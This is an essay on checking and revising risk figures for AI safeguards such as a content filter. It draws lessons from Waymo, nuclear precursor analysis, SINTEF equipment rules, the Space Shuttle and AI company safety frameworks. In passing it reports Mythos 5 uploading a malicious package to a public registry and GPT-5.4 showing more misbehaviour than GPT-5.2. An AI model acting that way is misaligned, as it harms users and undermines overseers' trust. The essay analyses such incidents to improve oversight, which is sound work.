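Waymo's cars may well cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, since they cause far fewer serious injuries. But this inference holds only if deaths fall along with injuries. The combined figure for deaths and serious injuries in Waymo's table cannot confirm that they do, because serious injuries greatly outnumber deaths.

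The record also does not cover freeways, which Waymo's human benchmarks exclude. In November 2026, California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service after cars entered restricted areas (SlashGear, *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*). According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents in under six weeks, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake, so counting each mile as a separate test may overstate the evidence.

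### When a new version takes over

The 271 million miles come from more than one version of Waymo's driving system. The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles running the fifth and sixth generations, and the company had just finished an update to correct how its cars respond to police hand signals. Pooling the miles assumes that later versions are at least as safe as earlier ones.

Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao studied this assumption in a 2020 paper on replacing software with a version thought to be better. They showed that using everything known about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic once the new version has passed some tests, even if it is certain to be no worse than the old one.

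Suppose the old filter has a 50% chance of being faultless and a 50% chance of missing 1 answer in 1,000. The new filter is faultless if the old one was, and otherwise misses 1 in 2,000, so it cannot be worse. An assessor who applies the old filter's probabilities to the new one, and then sees it pass 3,000 tests without a miss, puts the chance of missing the next answer at 1 in 21,000. The correct figure is 1 in 11,000, because a faulty new filter misses fewer answers than a faulty old one and is therefore more likely to pass every test.

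A developer can rarely be certain that an update is no worse than the version it replaces. Suppose long service has shown that the old version fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and the developer is 95% confident that the new version meets the same limit. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, the new version's chance of failing on its first demand could be as high as 5%. This worst case falls to about 1 in 2,100 after the new version handles 50 demands without failure, and to about 1 in 8,400 after 1,000. A modest new test can therefore bring the worst case close to the old version's limit, provided that the 95% confidence is justified.

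That confidence is hard to justify for language models. GPT-5.4 had a higher failure rate in use than GPT-5.2 in seven of the eight categories of misbehaviour in the earlier table, although some of the increases were small. A new model can be better at most tasks and still fail more often in the specific way that a risk assessment covers.

Frequent updates also leave little time to build a new record. If the invented service replaces its filter every three months, each version will screen about 250 dangerous answers. Even if it catches them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate will be 1.2%, twelve times the assumed figure.

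### Why airliners are different

New airliner models enter service with strict reliability targets and usually meet them, so engineers seem able to know a very low failure rate in advance. In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that tests and calculations could never establish such low rates, for much the same reasons that Butler and Finelli gave. He thinks people know that airliners are reliable because similar aircraft have flown for a very long time. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, investigators learn from each crash, and most of what engineers know about one model still applies to the next.

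If Downer is right, the evidence weakens whenever a new design departs from the old ones. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, belonged to a family with decades of service, but new flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Earlier models did not have that software, so their long record could not show that it was safe. The change had seemed small enough for the aircraft to enter service as another 737.

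An AI developer could copy part of the airline approach by leaving a filter unchanged for several years while updating the model it protects. This would avoid introducing new faults into the filter, but each new model would produce different answers, so the filter's earlier record might not predict how often it will miss answers it should block.

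## What should be done when delivered reliability differs from the assumed figure?

After a year in use, the filter in the worked example has received 1,000 dangerous answers. The risk assessment was based on one miss in 1,000, but a thorough review finds four. The operator should test whether the difference could be chance, find its cause, update the figure, rerun the assessment, act on the result and record the change. If the misses could be doing serious harm, the operator should put temporary protection in place first.

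### Could it be chance?

A filter that misses 1 in 1,000 would miss none of the 1,000 answers 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, two 18% of the time and three 6% of the time. It would miss four or more about 1.9% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. In an assessment with 50 such figures, about one a year would give a result this surprising even if all 50 were right.

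With so few misses, the operator is more likely to overlook a real problem. If the filter's true miss rate were 0.2%, twice the assumed figure, a year's record would have only a 14% chance of containing four or more misses. Even at 0.4%, the chance would be only 57%.

A plant operator can investigate a problem before the evidence is statistically significant. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008), written mainly at the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, sets out a procedure for oil and gas installations. It covers hidden failures, which stop a safety device from working but go unnoticed until a test or a real demand. The plant sets a target number of failures for each type of equipment by multiplying the number of devices, the time in service and the assumed failure rate. For 500 smoke detectors, each assumed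 to have one hidden failure per million hours, the target is about four failures a year. If the count is above the target, staff look for the cause and consider extra protection.

The filter's target would be one miss a year, so two misses in a year would be enough to start an investigation. A filter as good as assumed would still cause a false alarm in 26% of years, which seems acceptable when the investigation only involves reading two answers and checking a few logs. Changes that take more work should need stronger evidence.

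### Finding the cause

People should first read the four answers. If one is harmless, three misses remain, and chance would produce three or more about 8% of the time. They should also check whether the misses are related. If all four answers used the same disguise, the filter has one weakness that several users found. The 1.9% calculation then no longer applies, because it treats the misses as independent.

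If the misses are real, there are four likely explanations:

| Cause | What the operator would find | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The filter got worse | It now misses more of the original test answers | The filter's miss rate, and the filter itself |
| There were more demands | The filter faced 4,000 dangerous answers, not 1,000 | The number of requests or the model's compliance rate |
| The demands got harder | The filter does as well as before on the original test answers but worse on recent ones | The mix of answers |
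| The measurement changed | The new review method also finds extra misses in old records | The old figure, or the new count if the method raises false alarms |

Correcting the wrong figure can make the assessment worse. If an assessment assumed 1,000 answers a year and the filter actually missed four out of 4,000, the risk is four times higher than assumed because there were more answers, while the miss rate is still 0.1%. An assessor who also raised the miss rate fourfold would predict 16 misses a year instead of four.

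If the filter has to check more disguised answers than assumed, the assessor should keep the separate miss rates for ordinary and disguised answers and update the disguised share. For example, if the filter misses 0.05% of ordinary answers and 1.05% of disguised ones, a rise in the disguised share from 5% to 35% increases its overall miss rate from 0.1% to 0.4%.

A change in measurement can show that the old figure was always wrong. If earlier reviews found only one miss in four, the service has been running at four times the assessed risk since it opened, even though the filter has not got worse.

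These causes are easier to separate in software than in a pump. An operator who has kept the original filter, test answers and grader can run every combination of the old and new versions.

### How much weight should the old figure keep?

Once the operator is satisfied that the old and new evidence concern the same failure rate, the assessor can combine them. The assessor decides how many trials the old figure should count as, adds the new trials, and divides the total misses by the total trials. If the assumed 0.1% counts as one miss in 1,000 trials, and the new evidence is four misses in another 1,000, the new estimate is (1 + 4) / (1,000 + 1,000), or 0.25%. The estimated risk rises 2.5-fold, from one serious harm every 10,000 years to one every 4,000.

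| What the old figure is worth | New miss rate | One serious harm every |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40% | 2,500 years |
| 100 trials, 0.1 misses | 0.37% | 2,700 years |
| 1,000 trials, 1 miss | 0.25% | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 trials, 10 misses | 0.13% | 7,900 years |

The weight given to the old figure should depend on where it came from. A test on 10,000 representative answers might justify a weight of 10,000 trials, but an expert's guess would justify far less. The assessor should choose the weight before seeing the new data, because choosing it afterwards makes it possible to produce almost any answer between 0.1% and 0.4%.

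The assessor should discard the old figure instead of averaging it with the new data if the developer has replaced the filter, the demands have changed permanently, or the original test was faulty. In these cases, an average would describe neither past nor future reliability. The new data alone, with four misses, give an estimated miss rate of 0.4%, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.14% to 0.92%.

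Assessors should also discard the old figure if it conflicts so badly with the data that no average can reconcile them. Suppose the filter's supplier had claimed a miss rate of 1 in a million, and the assessor gave this claim the same weight as a million trials with one miss. Four misses in 1,000 answers would raise the estimate only to about 1 in 200,000. At that rate, the filter would have less than one chance in a billion of missing four answers out of 1,000, so the updated figure cannot be right either. A filter with a 0.25% miss rate, however, would miss four or more about 24% of the time.

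### The SINTEF rules

Hauge and Lundteigen deal with the same problem by asking how uncertain the original figure was. Besides the assumed failure rate λ, the assessor gives a more pessimistic rate λ<sub>c</sub>. These determine the weight of the old figure:

α = λ / (λ<sub>c</sub> − λ)² and γ = α × λ

The old figure then counts as γ failures in α hours. If the equipment has since had x failures in T hours, the new rate is (γ + x) / (α + T).

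Unless there is a reason to choose another value, λ<sub>c</sub> is twice λ. The old figure then counts as one failure over the period in which one was expected, the same weight as one miss in 1,000 trials for the filter.

In their example, a plant has 35 valves with an assumed rate of 2.9 failures per million hours. One valve fails in three years, or about 920,000 valve-hours. That record alone gives a rate of 1.1 per million hours, and combining it with the assumed rate gives 1.6.

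To guard against very optimistic claims, Hauge and Lundteigen never let the pessimistic rate fall below one failure per two million hours. Without this floor, it would take over 10,000 years of combined service to outweigh an assumed rate of one failure per 100 million hours. If an AI developer set a similar floor of 1 in 1,000 for a filter's pessimistic miss rate, the supplier's claim of 1 in a million would have almost no weight, and four misses in 1,000 would give a new estimate of 0.4%.

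They would drop the original figure altogether once the record is about as informative as typical design data, which they take to mean an upper 95% limit no more than about three times the estimate. For the equipment they cover, their rule of thumb is that the hours in service multiplied by the number of failures should exceed three million, and the valves fall short of this. Four misses by the filter give an upper limit 2.3 times the estimate, so by the same reasoning the operator would use 0.4%, not 0.25%. If there have been no failures, the original figure always stays in the calculation.

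The new rate can also change how often staff test the equipment. A hidden failure lasts until the next test, so halving the time between tests roughly halves the chance that a device is broken when someone needs it. Under the simpler of two methods, the plant may consider doubling the interval between tests if the observed rate is less than half the assumed rate and its whole 90% confidence interval is below the assumed rate. The plant must halve the time between tests if the observed rate is more than twice the assumed rate and the whole confidence interval is above it. For example, 800 smoke detectors were expected to have about 11 failures in two years but had only two, which would justify testing them half as often.

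A more flexible method adjusts the interval in proportion to the change in the failure rate, then rounds it towards the old interval. The valves' 12 months would become 22 by calculation and 18 after rounding. Hauge and Lundteigen describe this as conservative, but the rounding is safer only when the interval is being lengthened. If the valves had done badly and the calculation gave seven months, the rule would round it up to nine.

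The filter's record meets the condition for halving the interval between tests, since 0.4% is more than twice 0.1% and the whole confidence interval lies above 0.1%. But more frequent tests would help little, because a filter that misses a certain disguise will keep missing it until someone changes the filter. Testing more often helps only with faults that arise between tests and that staff can repair, such as an outage or a bad update. Hauge and Lundteigen recognise the same limit in plants. If several devices fail because of one repeated calibration error, they recommend removing the cause of the error instead of testing more often.

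### Rerunning the assessment and acting on it

An assessor who changes the filter's miss rate to 0.25% should also check the figures that depend on it. If the filter missed answers because they were disguised, the human reviewer may miss more of them too. If the reviewer passes 20% of them instead of 10%, the total risk would be five times the original. The new miss rate is also uncertain. With the 1,000-trial prior, it probably lies between 0.10% and 0.46%, so even if the reviewer still passes 10%, the total risk could be almost unchanged or more than four times the original.

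To bring the risk back to one harm in 10,000 years without improving the filter, the operator has to make another step 2.5 times safer. That would mean a reviewer who passes 4% of dangerous answers instead of 10%, or a model that complies with 0.4% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. After retraining the model, the operator would have to test it together with the filter again.

On Norwegian installations, operators must correct known dangerous failures immediately and provide other protection while any repair is delayed. The AI service's staff could send more answers to reviewers or restrict certain topics while they investigate. Hauge and Lundteigen also require staff to treat every software change as a modification of the safety system. Before making a change, staff must work out whether it affects other systems or makes separate layers of protection less independent.

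### Registers, triggers and safety cases

Four misses can contradict an assumption only if someone remembers what the assumption was. An assumption register lists each one with its evidence, its owner and a warning sign. For the invented service, it might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 dangerous requests a year | Last year's traffic | Operations | More than 10,000 in a month |
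| The model complies with 1% | Test on 5,000 requests | Model team | 65 or more failures when the test is repeated |
| The filter misses 0.1% | Supplier's test | Safeguards team | Two misses in a year to investigate, four to revise |
| The reviewer passes 10% | Drill with 100 planted answers | Review manager | 17 or more passed in a new drill |
| 0.1% of released answers cause serious harm | Expert judgement | Risk analyst | A credible report of someone using such an answer, or a much more capable model |

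If the assumed rates are right, the signs for the model and the reviewer would each appear by chance about 2% of the time. The last assumption has no threshold because nobody can count enough cases to set one.

The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a register of this kind for AI risk models, with a confidence level for each assumption. Incident databases, threat intelligence and records of how attackers use a model could then show which assumptions had probably failed. Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that it should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result or the failure of a core assumption.

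Triggers work only if someone is looking for them, so scheduled reviews are still a useful backstop. In the SINTEF scheme, the person responsible for the safety system checks the quality of failure reports every three months, compares failures with their targets every year, and recalculates failure rates every three years. A three-year interval would be far too long for most AI models, but the quarterly check would suit them.

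A register also helps keep documents consistent. Hauge and Lundteigen report that safety analyses sometimes assume one test interval while the maintenance system contains another. Similarly, a safety team at an AI company might still assume that reviewers read every flagged answer when the operations team has switched to checking only a sample.

Some developers present their assumptions in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes connecting the claims in such an argument to safety performance indicators, an approach borrowed from driverless cars. For the invented service, the yearly count of misses would be the indicator for the claim that the filter misses at most 0.1% of dangerous answers. If the count reached four, software would mark that claim as doubtful, along with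 every conclusion that depends on it. Nobody would have to find the affected conclusions by hand, but the software would not detect a cause of harm that the argument had left out.

### What AI companies have promised

Most published company frameworks contain no safeguard figure that evidence from use could contradict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. No company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less on monitoring for new risks after release. The scores are based on what the companies had written down, so some may have been doing more in practice.

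The companies have since revised some of these documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment may continue after deployment and draw on monitoring of released models. But "may" leaves OpenAI free to decide when evidence from use requires a new assessment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) introduces the company's plans for its safeguards and its Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. Anthropic expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to keep meeting its standard, but does not guarantee this because attackers adapt. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), a May revision refined how the company updates its account of an individual model's risks between regular reports.

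A company can respond strongly to contrary evidence, as OpenAI did in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that the Astra model might reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. But OpenAI was responding to a conspicuous incident, and a filter that misses four answers instead of one would not attract the same attention.

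The EU's code of practice has a more explicit trigger. A company that signs it agrees to update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks. A fourfold error in a filter's miss rate could qualify, but only if the original case relied on that rate. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so companies have considerable freedom over which figures to include.

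In the United States, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. They agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are due to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027.

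The auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the companies are to fix any problems found. But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord does not specify what auditors must test, and Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method. An auditor could therefore confirm that the invented service's filter is on, that it checks every answer and that staff read its alerts, without discovering that it misses four times as many answers as assumed. The companies could close this gap by giving auditors the assumption register and asking them to compare each figure with the record.

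### Who decides?

The people who run a safeguard usually know most about its failures, but they also have the most to lose from a bad figure. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Such arrangements were uncommon when Stelling and colleagues did their study, in which seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

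Some participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues thought developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them. The paper also warns against letting one organisation both audit a developer and provide services to it. For a single figure like the filter's miss rate, a simple version of this division would let the risk analyst raise it immediately but require someone outside the product team to approve any reduction.

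This asymmetry is useful because selective revision can make a system look safer without anyone inventing data. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, and its operator leaves out every year with two or more misses as unusual. The remaining years will average half a miss each, so the operator will conclude that the miss rate is 1 in 2,000. Comparing each year only with the last can also hide a gradual increase. If the miss rate grows by half every year, it will be about five times as high after four years, though no single year may look alarming. Hauge and Lundteigen avoid both problems by using the whole record since observation began, except for start-up problems and replaced equipment, and comparing it with the original assumption each time.

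Correcting an estimate is different from changing a limit. Raising the filter's estimated miss rate from 0.1% to 0.25% corrects the assessment. But if the company had promised no more than one serious harm in 10,000 years and now accepts one in 4,000 years so that the service can stay open, it has relaxed its standard. It may have good reasons to do so, but the filter's record doesn't justify the change.

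Anthropic's history shows how hard it can be to judge the difference. Its first policy required tests of its models' capabilities every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A missed deadline is not evidence that a model's capabilities change slowly enough to be tested half as often, though the extension may still have been right. Under the SINTEF rules, a plant needs a good failure record before it can double a test interval.

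In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to keep its models' risks acceptably low whatever its competitors do. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that this broke promises that many people had relied on. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic does publish a list of its changes. Stelling and colleagues found that without such lists, outsiders could not easily tell a justified revision from a weaker promise.

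Companies should still be able to lower failure estimates that are too cautious. The nuclear assessments that overestimated generator failures on 24-hour runs by a factor of three could have led plants to spend money on the wrong equipment. Extra testing can also cause failures through wear or mistakes. An AI service that overestimates how often its filter fails might hire reviewers to duplicate the filter's work when they would be more useful investigating new forms of misuse.

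It should therefore be possible to test less often, but only if the data are good and the change can be reversed. Hauge and Lundteigen recommend first checking that staff have recorded and classified all the failures, that the tests can reveal them, and that the record comes from the equipment now installed. If a plant doubles a one-year test interval and failures then become common in the third and fourth years, it may have to return to testing every year.

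## What can be checked when a failure is too rare or too harmful to wait for?

The operator in the last section could correct the filter's miss rate because the filter had missed some answers. The worked example's final estimate, one serious harm every 10,000 years, is much harder to correct. Confirming it by the zero-failure rule would take about 30,000 years without a serious harm, and finding it wrong could mean waiting for people to get hurt. Analysts can still learn from events that went part of the way to an accident, and they can test some steps of a risk model separately.

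### Precursors in nuclear plants

A precursor is an event that completes part of an accident sequence without causing the accident. In 1978, a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large risk assessment of commercial reactors, recommended making more use of operating records. The NRC has studied precursors at US reactors since 1979, and the accident at Three Mile Island in March of that year made the work urgent.

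NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Screen the reports that plants must send to the NRC, looking for events such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports drop out here.
2. Change the plant's risk model to match the event. Anything that failed or was out for maintenance gets a failure probability of 100%. Anything that worked keeps its usual failure probability.
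3. Calculate the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.
4. Vary the most uncertain assumptions, then have a second analyst and the plant's operator check the result.

In the second step, the analysts ignore which equipment worked, because they want to know how often an event like this one would lead to core damage. If they took that into account, the chance of core damage would always be zero.

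When staff discover a fault but nothing has set off an accident sequence, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, several faults, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, together raised that chance by 6 in 1,000. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

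### A storm in Iowa

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm with gusts of about 130 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators ran the safety equipment for about 25 hours. Storm debris blocked a strainer in the cooling water supply and reduced the flow to one generator, but operators bypassed the strainer, the generator kept running, and the core was unharmed.

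NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) estimates that such an event would lead to core damage 1 time in 1,250, with a 90% uncertainty interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. In the most likely sequence, which accounts for 35% of that probability, both generators fail, two other cooling systems also fail, and staff cannot restore power within half an hour.

The analysts had to correct the plant's risk model before they could use it. It did not allow for operators bypassing a blocked strainer, so they added that. It also gave portable backup equipment the same reliability as permanently installed machines, although early data suggested that portable generators were 3 to 10 times as likely not to start. The analysts therefore tripled the failure figures for the portable equipment. They also tried other assumptions:

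| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1 in 1,250 |
| Portable equipment fails 10 times as often as permanent equipment | 1 in 830 |
| The generator with the bypassed strainer is twice as likely to stop | 1 in 670 |
| Staff are five times as likely to make mistakes with portable equipment | 1 in 530 |
| No portable equipment | 1 in 130 |

Portable equipment reduces the estimated risk almost tenfold, but staff did not need it that day, and there were few records of how well it worked. The figures for staff mistakes were placeholders that the analysts judged reasonable.

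Precursor analysis is therefore only partly independent of the risk assessment. The power cut and the blocked strainer happened, but the chance that the rest of the accident would have followed comes from the model the analysts want to check. The event did improve that model, and NRC staff then estimated the risk from a similar storm at eight other plants (NRC's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights*).

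### Precursors in AI systems

An AI developer who has written down the possible accident sequences can use the same method. In the invented service, a dangerous answer that reaches the filter has only a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to serious harm, if the assumed figures are right. Such answers are too routine to count as precursors. These events are more serious:

| Event | What could still prevent serious harm | Chance of serious harm |
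|---|---|---|
| The filter misses a dangerous answer | The reviewer, or the answer turning out to be harmless | 1 in 10,000 |
| The filter is off for a day | The same | 1 in 3,650 |
| A dangerous answer reaches a user | The answer turning out to be harmless | 1 in 1,000 |

On an average day, the filter receives about 2.7 dangerous answers. A day without it therefore carries nearly three times the risk that the assessment allows for a whole year. Losing the filter for a day is a serious precursor even if the reviewer catches every dangerous answer.

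To compare precursors with the assessment, the analyst adds up their chances of leading to serious harm. If the filter misses one answer in a year, the total is 0.0001, the same as the assessed risk. If it misses four, the total is 0.0004, which suggests that something before the reviewer is worse than assumed. The analyst cannot use this comparison to test the reviewer's 10% miss rate or the 0.1% chance that a released answer does serious harm, because both figures come from the assessment. The analyst must also count each sequence at only one stage. Adding the 1,000 answers that reach the filter to the one that gets past it would count the same risk twice.

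Some AI incidents in 2026 look like precursors, such as Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to a public registry. To estimate how likely the package was to do much more damage, an analyst would need failure figures for the registry's defences and for the systems that might have run it. Jackson and colleagues report that near misses and precursors to catastrophic AI harm are poorly documented.

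The nuclear programme began with much better records. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the NRC stations inspectors permanently at every plant and can impose severe penalties, so almost every plant reports what the law requires. Even so, in 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors but left 53 other potentially significant events unquantified because analysing them was impractical or the reports lacked information. These events still deserve attention because, as Sattison points out, a risk model may be inadequate if analysts cannot place a noteworthy event anywhere in it.

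### Reactors

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a US reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. US plants had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt by that date was about 2%.

The precursors also suggested a higher risk. According to Sattison, analysts used 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 to estimate that severe core damage would happen about once in 430 reactor-years. That is 46 times the study's rate. For 1980 and 1981, after the NRC had ordered many changes at the plants, the estimate fell to about once in 6,250 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and extra protection, but warns against inferring longer trends from the programme's reports, because the programme's methods kept changing.

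A few events can make up most of these totals. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. The Iowa storm and one other event account for about 65% of their combined risk.

The study's estimate looks better against the longer record. US reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 22%. But the record is consistent with any steady rate between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000, so it does little to confirm the estimate. Plants have also changed since the study, partly because of Three Mile Island.

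Worldwide, reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, in which the study's rate would produce one core melt on average. Five reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If that rate were correct, the chance of five or more meltdowns would be 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. If they count as a single accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The comparison is also rough because the study examined only two US reactor designs, neither of which resembled Chernobyl's.

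### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the investigation, summarised by Big Think. Engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, as collectSPACE reports. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th and Columbia on the 113th.

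If the managers had been right, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, and the chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been less than 1 in a million. With the engineers' figure, the chance of losing two or more in 135 is 39%. The actual record of two losses in 135 flights is therefore strong evidence against the managers' figure. It doesn't confirm the engineers' exact figure, because it would fit any steady rate between about 1 loss in 550 flights and 1 in 19.

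After the Columbia accident in 2003, NASA raised its estimate of the danger of flying the shuttle. A spokesman attributed the increase to a better understanding of the craft (The New York Times, 2005). *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how, towards the end of the programme, NASA analysts applied the latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to the early missions. According to collectSPACE, they found a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and a 1 in 10 chance on each of the next 16.

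Those figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. The chance of one or none would be about 25%, so the record neither contradicts the figures nor confirms them, and the analysts already knew about both accidents. If the early flights were that dangerous, the overall rate of 1 in 68 does not describe either the early flights or the later, safer ones.

Challenger also had precursors. Hot gas burned through the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* notes that such seals had a long history of erosion that the designers had not expected. Some managers took the safe return of earlier flights with eroded seals as evidence of a safety margin, but Feynman argued that the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. A precursor analysis would have treated each of those flights as a partial failure and estimated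 how likely the rest of the seal was to burn through.

### Testing parts of an AI risk model

Researchers can't compare a risk model with the record of a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for one to happen would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend partial validation, which means checking individual steps or properties of the model.

Researchers can check some of a risk model's assumptions with an uplift study, a controlled trial of how much AI helps people with a task. Suppose a model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one stage of a cyberattack from 10% to 30%. Researchers recruit 100 novices and give half of them an AI system. Five of the 50 without AI succeed, and eight of the 50 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the group with AI runs from about 7% to 29%, so the assumed 30% is probably too high. But the trial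 is too small to show whether AI helped at all. Researchers should compare the model's assumptions with the trial's results before they add those results to the model.

Some of the steps that lead to a harmful failure are too dangerous to test. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. But the exercise tested only planning, not making or using a weapon, and today's models are much more capable. Carpenter and colleagues also ask whether the teams would have found more dangerous uses for the model with more time.

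Sensitivity analysis needs no new experiments. The analyst changes one figure at a time and checks how the total changes, as the NRC did for the Iowa storm. If a large change in a figure barely affects the total, an error in that figure matters less. Changing one figure at a time can miss the combined effect of several errors, so Jackson and colleagues also suggest Shapley values, which divide a combined change fairly among its causes.

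Suppose the invented service's filter misses four times as many answers as assumed and its reviewer passes twice as many. Together these changes make the risk eight times as high, an increase of seven times the original risk. Changing the filter's figure first adds three times the original risk, and changing it after the reviewer's adds six, for an average of 4.5. The same calculation for the reviewer gives 2.5. If the filter ranks above the reviewer under every one of several experts' estimates, the ranking is stable. Jackson and colleagues caution that a stable ranking does not make a model accurate, since all the experts could be missing the same cause of harm.

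Backtesting applies a model to a past period and compares its output with what happened. Cybercrime is the most promising area for this because ordinary attacks are common, but the data have serious problems. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues noted that damage estimates vary widely between sources. If two published totals for the same year differ by a factor of ten, a model could overestimate the true damage tenfold and still match one of them.

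Records of attacks rarely show which tools the attackers used, and public lists of software vulnerabilities usually leave out AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. As AI spreads, it will become harder to find recent attacks that did not involve it. Researchers would then have no current baseline for measuring how much AI helps attackers, except in trials with recruited participants.

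A backtest needs past incidents that the analysts did not use to build the model. Even if the model's estimates closely match such incidents of ordinary ransomware, that would not validate its estimate for a catastrophic attack on a power grid.

### The case for explicit figures

Anyone who releases an AI system has judged its risk acceptable, even if they haven't written down a number. Supporters of explicit figures argue that a number at least lets other people see and challenge that judgement. NASA's managers and engineers might all have agreed that the Shuttle was reasonably safe, yet their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Explicit figures can also be corrected. The Iowa analysts could correct the reliability figure for portable generators because the model contained a specific one.

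Jackson and colleagues add that building a model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to extend this to harms nobody has seen. One team would write detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters would independently estimate how likely and how costly each one is, and the two groups would then repeat the process. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a recent exercise, they had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reveal neglected dangers and to reduce exaggerated fears when a detailed scenario turns out to be implausible.

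### The case against relying on them

The same paper also contains one of the best arguments against such figures. Doctors testing a new drug know what liver damage looks like, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a complete list of the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that probabilities lose much of their meaning when people cannot list the possible outcomes. Readers can easily mistake a total for the known scenarios for the risk of the whole system.

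Some participants in the workshop feared that complicated models would give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Someone deciding whether to release a system may see a precise total but not the guesses behind it. Critics therefore argue that a figure nobody has checked against outcomes should not justify a release.

Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment can reply that the Shuttle managers' mistake was to trust a number without a proper analysis behind it. One lesson IEEE Spectrum draws from Challenger is to use such assessments more. The Reactor Safety Study also shows that published figures can be challenged. A review committee found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

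Critics can answer that this correction took more than three years, and that NASA's correction came only after seven astronauts had died on Challenger. AI developers now release new models every few months, so they could use a wrong figure to justify several releases before anyone discovers the error.

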